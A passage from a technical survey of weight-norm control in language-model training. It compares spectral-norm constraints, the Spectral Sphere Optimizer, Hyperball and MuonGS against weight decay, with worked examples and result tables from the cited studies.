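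A wider sweep of about 1,600 image classifiers and 800 small Transformers measured loss against a sensitivity bound, or Lipschitz bound. A network has a bound of K if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than Kd. For a simple network, multiplying the layers' spectral norms, adjusted for the layers' shapes, gives such a bound. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same bound, even with ordinary weight decay.

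A low bound can make a network harder to fool. One experiment compared two image classifiers with about 45% accuracy. The one trained using Muon with a soft cap had a bound of 15.2, and the one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,619. The first kept more of its accuracy when an attacker altered the images slightly. The networks differed in optimizer as well as constraint, so the cap may not account for the whole difference.

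The sensitivity of language models is much harder to bound. Standard attention has no finite sensitivity bound, and each residual connection, which adds a block's output to the running sum, can raise the bound. Newhouse and colleagues therefore removed the normalization layers, changed the scaling of attention and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. They trained 145-million-parameter models on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The limit applies to each matrix's spectral norm divided by √(m/n).

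| Constraint | Limit | Tokens | Sensitivity bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original NanoGPT speedrun model) | none | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Normalization | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Normalization | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
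| Normalization | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10 is small enough to be meaningful, but accuracy fell by nearly half. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as many tokens, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful for predicting how it behaves. The bound grows this large because the bounds of individual blocks multiply. With a limit of 16, one feed-forward block can raise the total about tenfold, and an attention block can raise it far more because its own bound grows with the size of the vectors it receives.

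In practice, the activations stayed small, far below the worst case. The constraints did have an effect, since the modified architecture diverged without them. But the fall in the largest activation from 148,480 to 160 overstates that effect, because another unconstrained baseline, with a different architecture, reached only 1,464.

A 2-million-parameter Transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on a far easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than a public baseline's 1.47, but the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

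### The spectral sphere

Normalization lets the optimizer take any step and then corrects the result. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead look for the best step among those that leave the spectral norm unchanged. They call the set of matrices with spectral norm R the spectral sphere, and choose R = c√(m/n) to satisfy the spectral condition.

The change in W is −ηRΦ, where Φ has a spectral norm of 1. For a small step, the loss falls by ηR⟨G, Φ⟩, where G is the gradient (in practice the momentum matrix) and the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. Without further conditions, the Φ that lowers the loss most is Muon's orthogonalized matrix, msign(G).

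The condition is that W − ηRΦ also has spectral norm R. The gradient of the spectral norm is Θ = u₁v₁ᵀ, as in Su's derivation, so to first order the step changes the norm by −ηR⟨Θ, Φ⟩. The norm stays the same if

⟨Θ, Φ⟩ = 0

Adding a multiple sΘ to G makes no difference to the objective for any Φ that meets this condition. The best step is therefore

Φ = msign(G + sΘ)

with s chosen so that ⟨Θ, Φ⟩ = 0. As s increases, ⟨Θ, Φ⟩ never decreases, and it goes from −1 to 1, so the optimizer can find s by repeatedly halving an interval.

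For example, suppose W has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so R = 2, and G has rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1). Muon's Φ has rows (0.45, 0.89) and (−0.89, 0.45). With η = 0.01, its step lowers the spectral norm to 1.991. Choosing s = −2 instead gives Φ with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the norm after the step is 2.0001. Keeping W on the sphere makes the predicted fall in loss about 11% smaller than under Muon.

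The remaining error of 0.0001 comes from second-order terms and would build up over many steps. The Spectral Sphere Optimizer (SSO) removes it by multiplying W by R/‖W‖₂, a correction called retraction. A simpler variant, MuonSphere, sets s to zero, so it takes Muon's step and uses only retraction to keep the spectral norm at R.

A radius constant c of about 2 gave the lowest loss, and larger values produced larger activations. Training software often stores the query, key and value matrices of all heads as one large matrix, but treating each head's matrices separately worked noticeably better. Splitting the feed-forward matrices in the same way made almost no difference.

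#### Results at larger scale

Xie and colleagues trained a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. AdamW reached a validation loss of 2.588 after 23,000 steps. Muon reached that loss in 12% fewer steps and SSO in 19% fewer. All three used a learning rate of 0.005, the best value for AdamW, although 0.01 worked better for Muon and SSO. Average accuracy on eight downstream tests was 54.75% for AdamW, 55.26% for Muon, 56.19% for MuonSphere and 56.35% for SSO. MuonSphere improved on Muon by almost as much as SSO did, though differences this small could partly reflect chance.

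A separate experiment gives a fairer comparison with Muon, because it tried nine learning rates for each optimizer. The models had 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. Xie, Luo and colleagues' conference slides, *Controlled LLM Training On The Spectral Sphere*, give the best losses:

| Width | Muon | SSO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.4649 | 3.4578 | 0.007 |
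| 512 | 3.1240 | 3.1119 | 0.012 |
| 1,024 | 2.8506 | 2.8383 | 0.012 |
| 2,048 | 2.6608 | 2.6481 | 0.013 |

SSO's gain over Muon is small but consistent. The best learning rate stayed the same across widths for SSO but shifted for Muon. However, Muon's λ was 0.1 throughout, and Xin's tuning experiments with scaled decay show that an untuned λ can account for a gap of this size.

The mixture-of-experts model had 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. Each expert layer sent each token to four of 64 experts and to one shared expert. SSO had the lowest validation loss and spread tokens most evenly across the experts. AdamW's routing was much less even, with frequent spikes, and Muon was in between.

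As a stress test, Xie and colleagues then deepened the 28-layer dense design to 200 narrow layers. AdamW's training loss spiked often, while SSO's was the lowest and smoothest. This is good evidence that SSO tolerates difficult architectures better than AdamW. The test is less informative about ordinary models trained with Muon, whose activations drifted only mildly in the 1.7-billion-parameter run. Activations under AdamW were roughly a hundred times larger.

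An outside comparison supports the basic result. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested three methods that fix a norm: SSO, a version of Muon with a fixed Frobenius norm, and a new method called MuonS. All three beat Muon with weight decay, and MuonS had the lowest loss. Fixing some norm therefore seems to help, but the comparison gives no reason to think it has to be the spectral norm.

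### What the calculations cost

A full singular value decomposition would make all of these methods exact, but it runs slowly on GPUs and usually needs high-precision numbers, so developers use two tools that need less compute.

Power iteration finds only the top singular component. It starts with any vector x and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWx, rescaled to length 1. Each round shrinks the other components relative to the top one by a factor of at least (σ₁/σ₂)², which is 36 for singular values of 3 and 0.5. A round needs only two matrix-vector products, so for a 4,096-wide matrix, ten rounds take about 3,000 times less arithmetic than Muon's five Newton–Schulz iterations. The singular vectors change slowly during training, so SSO starts from the previous step's result and needs only a few rounds.

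Matrix polynomials act on all the singular values at once but require more computation. The soft cap takes four matrix multiplications, compared with 15 in Muon's usual orthogonalization. The hard cap requires orthogonalizing twice, which Su considers too computationally demanding in 32-bit precision. Su suggests capping only the largest singular value at each step, assuming the matrix changes slowly enough during training for this to be sufficient.

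SSO costs more again because every trial value of s requires a new orthogonalization, and the search takes five to seven trials on average after finding a suitable interval. On Nvidia B200 GPUs, Xie and colleagues measured these times for a step of 4 million tokens:

| Optimizer | Seconds per step | Compared with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6.73 | −2.1% |
| Muon | 6.88 | |
| MuonSphere | 6.95 | +1.0% |
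| SSO | 7.67 | +11.5% |

Their first implementation of SSO took 10.93 seconds, so further engineering might reduce the extra time. For now, that extra time cancels SSO's advantage over Muon in the dense run. Multiplying the number of steps needed to reach AdamW's loss by the time per step gives a total time about 10% lower than AdamW's for Muon and 8% lower for SSO. MuonSphere seems the better tradeoff, and Xie and colleagues recommend it when limiting compute is the priority.

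The search may add little because an orthogonalized update spreads its strength over hundreds or thousands of directions, so only a tiny part of it usually affects the top singular value. On a random 1,024 × 3,072 matrix, the required s was almost exactly zero. Real gradients are not random, but MuonSphere's results suggest that the correction is often small for them too.

### When several singular values are nearly tied

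If σ₁ and σ₂ are exactly equal, the spectral norm has no unique gradient, because either pair of directions could define it. Exact ties almost never occur, but near ties are normal in wide matrices. In the random 4,096-wide matrix, about five singular values are within 1% of the largest.

Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values, σ₁ and σ₂, are nearly equal. If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, ten rounds reduce the unwanted component by only 18%. Su regards this as harmless because the result is a mixture of two directions that both need shrinking.

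The bigger problem is that lowering one singular value may hardly lower the norm. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2.99 and ηλ = 0.01, spectral weight decay lowers the first to 2.97, but the norm falls only to 2.99. A run of updates that increases many singular values can therefore raise the norm faster than spectral weight decay lowers it by shrinking one value per step. Su accepts that some matrices will exceed the limit for a while and expects them to return below it as the learning rate falls. Tracking the top k directions would let the optimizer cap k values per step, but would require more computation. Normalization and retraction avoid the problem because they scale down all the singular values together.

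Near ties also matter for Muon++, which Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under µP*, proposed as a way to hold the spectral norm without rescaling the weights. Before orthogonalizing, Muon++ removes every part of the momentum matrix that involves u₁ or v₁. The update then cannot touch the top singular component, so the spectral norm stays at its starting value S as long as no other singular value overtakes it. Zhao proves that this is guaranteed if

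ηS ≤ σ₁ − σ₂

If the singular values are 1 and 0.2, an update of size 0.9 can raise the second to 1.1, which breaks the limit.

Zhao expects the condition to hold for widths up to about 4,096 when the learning rate is small. That seems optimistic for the start of training. Random-matrix theory gives a typical gap of about 0.25% of σ₁ at that width, so η would have to be below roughly 0.0025, half the rate in Xie and colleagues' dense run. The gap may widen as training gives the matrix more structure, and Zhao offers a second version that rescales the weights when necessary. Oddly, while the condition holds, Muon++ leaves the top component exactly as it was at random initialization, whereas under SSO its directions can still change.

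### Whether a spectral constraint replaces weight decay

Xie and colleagues drop weight decay for the hidden matrices because fixing the spectral norm already limits the Frobenius norm, which for an m × n matrix can be at most √min(m, n) times the spectral norm. For a 4,096-wide square matrix with spectral norm R = 2, the maximum is 128. A random matrix with that spectral norm starts at 64, so its Frobenius norm can at most double and its effective learning rate can at most halve. Muon has no such limit, and its training became unstable when they removed weight decay.

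Zhao objects that explicit constraints don't make decay redundant. If a minimum of the loss lies within the limit, a method that only enforces the limit can settle there, whereas decay keeps pulling the weights away from it. In the earlier one-weight example, a cap of 2 would have no effect and gradient descent would reach the minimum at 1, but with decay it stops at 0.91.

The objection is correct for caps and for Muon++ without rescaling. It barely applies to SSO or MuonSphere, because rescaling the whole matrix to a fixed norm almost completely undoes a uniform shrinkage. It also shows only that decay would act differently from a cap. Zhao does not test whether the difference helps, and in the example decay makes the result worse.

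A cap leaves singular values below the limit free to grow, which lowers the effective learning rate. Decay might still help a capped model by counteracting that growth. Newhouse and colleagues thought all their constraints might benefit from added decay, but left it out to measure each constraint on its own.

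## What happens when the overall norm is fixed?

A fixed Frobenius norm limits all the singular values together, whereas a spectral cap leaves the smaller ones free to grow. Rescaling an N × N matrix to a set Frobenius norm also takes only about N² operations, while an exact singular value decomposition takes about N³.

Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues introduced in a December 2025 blog post and developed in a June 2026 paper, fixes the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix and of each update. It wraps another optimizer, such as Adam (AdamH) or Muon (MuonH), and uses no weight decay on the matrices it controls.

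### The Hyperball step

Hyperball records the starting Frobenius norm R of each matrix. Once the base optimizer has computed an update u, one step runs as follows.

1. Divide u by its Frobenius norm, so that its length is 1.
2. Multiply the result by ηR and subtract it from W.
3. Rescale W so that its Frobenius norm is R again.

Suppose W has one row, (3, 4), so R = 5. If u is (0.3, 0) and η = 0.1, the first step rescales u to (1, 0). The second step moves W by ηR = 0.5, to (2.5, 4), which has a norm of 4.72. The third step multiplies both entries by 1.06, which gives (2.65, 4.24) and restores the norm to 5. An update of (30, 0) would have led to the same weights.

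When the norm is fixed, an update perpendicular to W turns it by about η radians, where η is the learning rate, whatever the size of the matrix. In the example, W turns by 0.085 radians instead of 0.1 because part of the update pointed along W and the rescaling cancelled that part. Under Hyperball, a tenfold cut in η cuts the angular step tenfold at once, whereas under weight decay the angular step depends on ηλ and reaches its predicted value only after the norm has settled.

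Normalizing the update matters more for Adam than for Muon. A full-rank Muon update already has an almost constant Frobenius norm, so normalizing it mainly cancels the factor for matrix shape. Adam's updates get shorter when successive gradients point in different directions, and Hyperball removes that variation.

### Which parameters keep their freedom

Wen and colleagues apply the constraint to the attention and feed-forward matrices. They train the embeddings, the normalization gains and the other small parameters with ordinary Adam, because the size of these parameters can carry information that the model needs.

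The gains also keep the constraint from restricting the model much, since a gain in front of a matrix can make up for the matrix's fixed size. This is exact when each matrix has its own gain, but in a Transformer the query, key and value matrices share one. In models that also normalize queries and keys, as Wen and colleagues' do, the size of the query and key matrices has no effect, so the shared gain can set the scale of the values. The feed-forward output matrix has no gain directly in front of it, and a nonlinear function separates it from the nearest one, so fixing its norm could restrict the model a little. In Hägele and colleagues' ablations, adding trained row and column gains to a fixed-norm matrix noticeably lowered the loss, which suggests that fixing the norm removes some useful freedom.

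### How much faster training gets

Wen and colleagues measured speed by fitting a curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens. A method has a token-equivalent speedup of 20% if AdamW would need 1.2 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. They trained Qwen3-style models with up to 1.2 billion parameters for one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay had a speedup of about 10%, while Muon Hyperball's was 20–30% and grew with training length. Both figures are relative to AdamW, so Hyperball's speedup over Muon with weight decay is roughly 9–18%.

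Hyperball runs had a slightly higher loss at first and overtook the runs with decay as the learning rate fell.

The advantage is much less clear in short runs. On the optimization track of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the model and data are fixed and only the number of steps counts, the results were:

| Base optimizer | With weight decay | With Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.2790 after 5,625 steps | 3.2741 after 4,875 steps |
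| Muon | 3.2790 after 3,325 steps | 3.2782 after 3,325 steps |
| NorMuon | 3.2789 after 3,250 steps | 3.2778 after 3,250 steps |

Adam reached a lower loss in 13% fewer steps. Muon and NorMuon took the same number of steps as before, and their loss fell by only about 0.001. The fastest entry in the comparison combined Hyperball with KL-SOAP, another optimizer that uses the matrix structure of the gradient, and took 3,125 steps.

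Hyperball's advantage was clearer in longer training runs. In a 130-million-parameter model, Muon Hyperball beat Muon with weight decay at every budget from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens (almost 1,000 tokens per parameter). Curves fitted to the results level off at a loss of 3.065 for Hyperball and 3.079 for weight decay. For this sweep, Wen and colleagues report tuning the learning rate at each budget but do not mention tuning λ, so better-tuned decay might have closed part of the gap.

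Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Muon Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW baseline's. They chose the settings of both runs by hand, and the runs also differed in base optimizer. The result shows that Hyperball works at this size, but Muon alone might account for much of the gain.

### Why weight decay becomes redundant

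Adding decoupled decay to Hyperball would do almost nothing, as a line of algebra shows. Let û be the update after normalization. With decay, the weights before rescaling are

(1 − ηλ)W − ηRû = (1 − ηλ) × [W − (η/(1 − ηλ)) × Rû]

The factor in front of the square brackets is positive as long as ηλ is below 1. It changes the length of the matrix but not its direction, and the rescaling to R cancels it. What remains is exactly a Hyperball step without decay, at the learning rate

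η/(1 − ηλ)

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the learning rate rises by 0.1%, to 0.01001. Even a λ of 1 would raise it by only 1%.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*. After rescaling, a small update changes W to first order only through its component perpendicular to W. The decay term is parallel to W, so any effect it has is of order η². The algebra above gives this effect exactly.

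The same cancellation happens whenever a method rescales the whole matrix to a fixed norm of any kind, such as the spectral norm in MuonSphere. It also happens when a method rescales each row separately, because decay shrinks all rows by the same factor. It does not happen with an L2 penalty, which the optimizer processes together with the gradient.

Capping singular values differs from fixing the overall norm because a cap can only make a matrix smaller. For example, if a matrix has singular values of 2 and 1, with a cap of 2 and an exaggerated ηλ of 0.01, one decay step reduces them to 1.98 and 0.99. Rescaling to the original norm would restore 2 and 1, but the cap leaves both values unchanged because neither exceeds it. After 100 such steps without other updates, the capped matrix would have singular values of 0.73 and 0.37. Decay therefore still affects the weights separately from the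 cap and has its own coefficient to tune.

### Does one learning rate suit every model size?

If η sets the angle directly, the best η might stay the same as a model grows. In the original blog post, Wen, Dang and colleagues said that Hyperball lets hyperparameters transfer "without retuning". Their experiments support this for width and depth. They varied the number of layers from 4 to 512, with a width of 128 and 10 billion tokens per run. The best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 for both Hyperball versions, about 3 for AdamW and about 4 for Muon with decay. The factor for Hyperball was also about 1.4 when they used four layers and varied the width from 128 to 2,048.

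The learning rates in these sweeps were spaced by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), so the measured drift is a single grid step, the smallest the experiment could detect.

Ren and colleagues dispute the claim about depth. They developed HyperP, a set of rules for tuning Muon Hyperball's learning rate once on a small model and converting it for larger ones:

| What changes | Adjustment to the learning rate |
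|---|---|
| Width | none |
| Number of layers, L | proportional to 1/√L |
| Training tokens, T | proportional to T^(−0.32) |
| Number and share of active experts | none |

#### Width and depth

The width rule depends on the singular values being similar in size, which Muon's updates encourage. The outputs of a matrix with the usual random initialization then have the same typical size at any width, and η sets the relative change. This agrees with the results of Kosson and colleagues, who found that models of different widths needed equal relative updates after the start of training.

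Suppose a network with L blocks multiplies each block's output by 1/√L before adding it to the running sum. One Hyperball step with learning rate η then changes each block's contribution by an amount proportional to η/√L. If the changes from all L blocks reinforce one another, the total change is proportional to L × η/√L = η√L, so keeping it constant as depth grows requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√L.

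That is a worst case. If the changes were unrelated, they would add up to only √L × η/√L = η, and depth would not matter. Measurements conflict on which case holds. When Ren and colleagues increased depth from 8 to 24 layers, with width growing in proportion, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008, a factor of 2, compared with the 1.7 that the 1/√L rule predicts. When they applied the rule, the best base rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. Wen and colleagues varied depth from 4 to 512 layers and found that the best rate fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas the rule predicts 11. Their models were extremely narrow and used a different arrangement of normalization layers, either of which might explain the disagreement.

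Ignoring the rule does little harm in a small model but more in a large one. Without the rule, raising the learning rate from its best value to 0.020 increased the loss by 0.023 in the 8-layer model and by 0.098 in the 20-layer model.

#### Training length

The rule for tokens has no theory behind it. Ren and colleagues trained a 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the best learning rates:

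η = 24.27 × T^(−0.32)

The fit gives a best learning rate of about 0.015 for the shortest run and 0.006 for the longest. Each doubling of the training length lowers the best rate by 20%, so a developer who lengthens a Hyperball run has to lower the learning rate. Predicting the best rate for each training length from the other lengths gave an average error of 1.5%. An earlier study of AdamW found the same exponent, so the dependence on training length does not seem to be a side effect of weight decay.

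#### Mixture-of-experts models

The best learning rate barely depended on how the experts were arranged. When Ren and colleagues increased the total number of parameters from 208 million to 3.3 billion while keeping 208 million active, the best rate stayed between 0.012 and 0.016. It varied even less, from 0.012 to 0.014, when they increased the number of active experts per token from 2 to 64.

They also changed how a layer combines its experts. If k experts have unrelated outputs of similar size and each gets a weight of 1/k, their sum is typically smaller than one expert's output by a factor of √k, so with 16 experts it is a quarter of the size. Taking the square root of each weight keeps the size constant, and this lowered the loss by 0.018 with two active experts and by 0.009 with 32.

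#### How much of the gain comes from the fixed norm

At the smallest size, Ren and colleagues searched over η and λ for Muon. Its best loss was 2.479, compared with 2.475 for Muon Hyperball. Muon's loss rose to 2.500 when the decay coefficient λ was four times its best value. So at this scale, the main benefit of Muon Hyperball over well-tuned Muon was having one fewer setting to tune.

They then scaled three recipes up to 3.8 billion parameters, with 50 tokens per parameter, and estimated how much compute Muon with decay would need to match each recipe's loss. At the largest size, it would need 1.58 times as much compute as Hyperball with the HyperP rules. Hyperball *without* those rules did worse than Muon, which would need only 0.70 times as much compute to match it.

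The 1.58 figure probably overstates what fixing the norm contributes. The number of tokens grew about 18-fold over the experiment, and the HyperP rule lowered the learning rate by about 60% in response. The Muon baseline was adjusted for width and depth but not for training length, although the AdamW result suggests the baseline may have needed that adjustment too. The poor result for plain Hyperball shows how much a missing adjustment can worsen performance.

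HyperP also kept training stable as models grew. In mixture-of-experts models with 913 million to 13.3 billion total parameters, six warning signs, including very large attention scores and extreme activations, did not get worse with size. A fixed norm guarantees a bound on a layer's outputs, but the bound is loose. The square-root weights used to combine the experts also helped. In one Hyperball model, a measure of the scores used to choose experts climbed from about 25 to over 190 without these weights, but stayed below 40 with them.

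### Does the norm have to be fixed at all?

Glentis and colleagues argue that slow growth is good enough. Their optimizer, MuonGS (October 2026), removes the part of each Muon update O that points along the weights and leaves the norm otherwise alone:

Õ = O − (⟨W, O⟩ / ‖W‖²) × W  
W ← W − ηÕ

For W = (3, 4) and an update of (1, 0), the part of the update along W is (0.36, 0.48), and removing it leaves (0.64, −0.48). Subtracting 0.5 times this from W gives (2.68, 4.24), almost the same as the Hyperball result. The norm rises from 5 to 5.016 and is not scaled back to 5.

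AdamP, a 2020 variant of Adam, makes the same correction, but only for weights that appear to be scale-invariant. MuonGS applies it to every matrix that Muon trains.

Because the corrected update is perpendicular to W, the squared norm grows by exactly η²‖Õ‖² per step. If p is the smaller dimension of the matrix, an orthogonalized update has a squared norm of at most p, so after t steps at a constant learning rate

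‖W‖² ≤ ‖W₀‖² + pη²t

The norm therefore grows at most in proportion to √t, not t as in plain Muon's worst case.

#### Accumulated effective learning rate

To compare methods, Glentis and colleagues add up the effective learning rate over a run of T steps:

C = η₀/‖W₀‖ + η₁/‖W₁‖ + … + η_(T−1)/‖W_(T−1)‖

This total limits how much the weights can change during training. Between any two points in a run, the net change in W, divided by the larger of W's norms at those points, is at most √p times the increase in C. If C stops growing, the weights can barely change relative to their size.

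The table shows the theory's guarantees for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix over a run of 100,000 steps with η constant at 0.01. The matrix's starting norm and the norm of each Muon update are both 64. The last two columns give √p × C, roughly the sum of all the relative step sizes.

| Method | Largest possible growth in norm | Guaranteed √p × C, whole run | Guaranteed √p × C, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
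| Muon without decay | 1,001-fold | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| Muon with λ = 0.1 | 10-fold | 100 | 50 |
| MuonGS | 3.3-fold | 463 | 173 |
| Fixed norm | none | 1,000 | 500 |

In the long run, the guarantee grows in proportion to √T for MuonGS and to T for weight decay, so weight decay should eventually do better. With these settings, that would take 3.6 million steps.

Real runs are less extreme than plain Muon's worst case, but a 160-million-parameter model showed the same tendency. In 20,000-step runs without decay, raising Muon's learning rate 16-fold increased C only from 0.165 to 0.190, because larger updates also made the weights grow faster. With decay, a higher learning rate increased C more. The best runs with decay had a C between 0.3 and 0.4 and a perplexity of about 22.0, compared with 22.49 for the best run without decay.

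These figures fit the idea that Muon without decay moves too little late in training, but they don't prove it. The limit on movement is not very strict, since even the worst case in the table would let the weights change by up to 69% of their norm during the second half of the run. A larger C also doesn't always mean a lower loss. A fixed norm guarantees about twice as much accumulation as MuonGS in the table, yet MuonGS did better in the longer experiments. Glentis and colleagues say that enough accumulation is necessary but not sufficient for continued exploration, and they leave open what rate of norm growth is best.

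#### Results against Muon Hyperball

They trained models with 160 and 400 million parameters for one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens, up to 25 billion tokens for the smaller model and 63 billion for the larger. At the longer training lengths, MuonGS had a lower loss than Muon Hyperball and would need about 7–15% fewer tokens to match it. MuonGS also had the lower loss in a mixture-of-experts model with a billion parameters, 135 million of them active, at both 10.8 and 21.6 billion tokens.

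The comparison is fair in its choice of learning rates, which were tuned separately for each method, model and training length. Hyperball therefore did not lose simply because its learning rate was too high for a long run.

A likelier explanation is that the two methods slow the rotation of the weights differently. As the weights grow under MuonGS, each update turns them less, even while the nominal learning rate is constant. Hyperball turns them at the rate set by the schedule, which in the dense models stayed at its peak for the first 15% of the run and then fell linearly to zero. Gradually reducing the angular step also improved Angular Muown, which keeps row lengths fixed. Hyperball might therefore match MuonGS with a different schedule.

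Unlike Hyperball, MuonGS lets weight norms grow. Most Transformer matrices are only approximately scale-invariant, so this growth can change the balance between blocks. In the example, the norm could grow threefold in 100,000 steps and tenfold in a million. The experiments used models too small and runs too short to show whether this causes problems.

### Batch size changes which optimizer is best

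Hyperball needs a base optimizer, and the best choice depends on the batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained the NanoGPT benchmark model on about 1.7 billion tokens with batches of 128,000 to 2 million tokens. They compared Adam, Lion, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP and retuned every optimizer at every batch size. (Shampoo and SOAP both use running statistics of how a gradient's rows and columns vary together. SOAP uses them to choose directions and then runs Adam along those directions.)

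With Hyperball, KL-SOAP had the lowest loss for batches of up to 1 million tokens, although its lead over Shampoo at 1 million was only 0.0003. Shampoo had the lowest loss at 2 million. The ranking changed similarly under weight decay. SOAP led by up to 0.012 at the smaller batch sizes but fell to third at 2 million, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens but trailed it by 0.0037 at 2 million.

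Dang and colleagues attribute the reversals to noise. An optimizer that reshapes the gradient strongly makes faster progress in flat directions but also amplifies the noise there. Larger batches have less noise but allow fewer steps, so the faster progress matters more. Fixing the weight norm changes neither the faster progress nor the amplified noise. However, the experiments at the largest batch size lasted only about 850 steps, so the exact crossover points may not apply to a full pretraining run.

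The learning rate also has to change with the batch size. Ren and colleagues found that Muon Hyperball's best rate grew with the 0.56 power of the batch size, so a batch eight times larger needs a rate about 3.2 times higher. For Muon with decay, Dang and colleagues' best rule for batches of 1 and 2 million tokens left η unchanged and raised λ in proportion to the batch size. At equilibrium, the angular step is proportional to √(ηλ), so under this rule it grows with the 0.5 power of the batch size. The two rules therefore increase how fast the weights turn by nearly the same factor as the batch grows.

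### Use in large training runs

Most large published models still rely on weight decay, including the open mixture-of-experts models whose recipes Apte collected. Inkling's scaled decay and Kimi K2's QK-Clip give some extra control over weight size, but neither fixes the norm of every matrix.

Software for Hyperball is becoming easier to obtain. An NVIDIA optimizer library includes a version of Muon with the Hyperball constraint (*Source code for emerging_optimizers.orthogonalized_optimizers.muon_hyperball*). Its inclusion doesn't establish that anyone has used it to train a production model.

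The published experiments also don't combine large models with long training. According to Apte, the large open models trained on several hundred tokens per active parameter. Wen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Hyperball run used about 20 tokens per parameter, and Ren and colleagues' scaling runs used 50. The Hyperball runs with 800 or more tokens per parameter used models of only 130 and 208 million parameters, and MuonGS's advantage over Hyperball in long runs was measured on models of similar size.

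## Do the gains come from the norm or from the effective learning rate?

Controlling the size of a weight matrix also changes how far each update moves it relative to that size. When a run with weight decay or Hyperball reaches a lower loss, the cause could be the controlled norm or the larger relative step, which a developer might get more simply by changing the learning-rate schedule. Some earlier results favour the step-size explanation. D'Angelo and colleagues used a different schedule to reproduce the full effect of weight decay on a small GPT-2, at least in 32-bit precision. MuonGS beat Hyperball in long runs while letting the weights grow.

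In 2026, four research groups tested the idea directly by giving runs with different weight norms the same effective learning rate at every step.

### Matching one run to another

Suppose run A uses weight decay and run B does not. The experimenter trains A first and records the effective learning rate of each matrix at every step. Run B starts from the same weights, sees the same data in the same order, and sets its own learning rate to

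η_B = (η_A / ‖W_A‖) × ‖W_B‖

If a matrix in A has a norm of 50 and a learning rate of 0.001 at some step, and the same matrix in B has grown to a norm of 100, B uses a learning rate of 0.002. Multiplied by these learning rates, an update of a given size changes both matrices by the same proportion. If only the relative step matters, the loss curves should coincide even though B's weights are twice as large. Hyperball divides each update by the update's norm U before applying it, so its learning rate η has to be converted to an effective learning rate of η/U.

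Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the group that scaled up Muon) also ran a stricter version in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They fixed one schedule of effective learning rates and matched it using very different nominal schedules, which rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated. After every step, they rescaled the weights to the norm that kept the effective learning rate on schedule.

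The 26 comparisons covered models with up to about a billion parameters, three datasets and three optimizers (AdamW, Muon and Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient). The median gap in training loss, averaged over the run, was 0.0025, and every gap was below 0.005. Changing only the random initialization of one model had a larger effect, moving the loss by 0.011, and changing only the data order moved it by 0.016.

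The matched runs shared their random seeds, so they should stay closer together than runs with different seeds. It is therefore better to compare the gap between them with the effects to be explained than with the variation between seeds. A gap of 0.0025 is small compared with the 0.014 between the fitted limits for Hyperball and weight decay in Wen and colleagues' long runs, but not compared with the 0.004 by which Muon Hyperball beat carefully tuned Muon in Ren and colleagues' smallest model.

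The same method worked on ordinary decay and Hyperball runs of a 124-million-parameter model, with the norms left to evolve freely. An AdamW run without decay followed a run with λ = 0.1 to within 0.0048 on average. After a brief mismatch at the start of matching, Muon with decay followed Muon Hyperball to within 0.0012 from step 7,500 onward. The reverse match had a gap of 0.0025.

Liu and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the loss curve from the learning-rate schedule, using four runs without Hyperball. On two Hyperball runs, its typical error was 0.021 with effective learning rates and 0.251 with nominal ones. This twelvefold difference overstates the benefit of using effective rates, because Hyperball's learning rate is roughly an angle, so its units differ from those of AdamW's. On new runs without Hyperball, where the units match, using the effective rate lowered the error from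 0.024 to 0.013.

### The outward part of an update

Hyperball also cancels the part of each update that points outward, and this could be a separate source of its advantage. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, checked by working out exactly how far one step turns a matrix. With weight decay, and with c again as the cosine between W and the optimizer's change to it (positive when the change points outward), the angle φ is given by

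tan φ = ηU√(1 − c²) / ((1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + ηcU)

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1, U = 819, ‖W‖ = 100 and c = 0.05, the matrix turns by 0.00818 radians, compared with 0.00819 if c were zero, so the outward part barely affects how far the matrix turns in the current step. But it increases the norm by 0.041, about twelve times as much as the sideways part does, and a matrix with a larger norm turns less in later steps.

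The measurements agree with the calculation for single steps. After the start of training, the learning-rate schedule and the growth of the norm accounted for most of the change in the angular effective learning rate, while c had little direct influence. Xiao and colleagues do not rule out that c has a slower, indirect effect through the norm.

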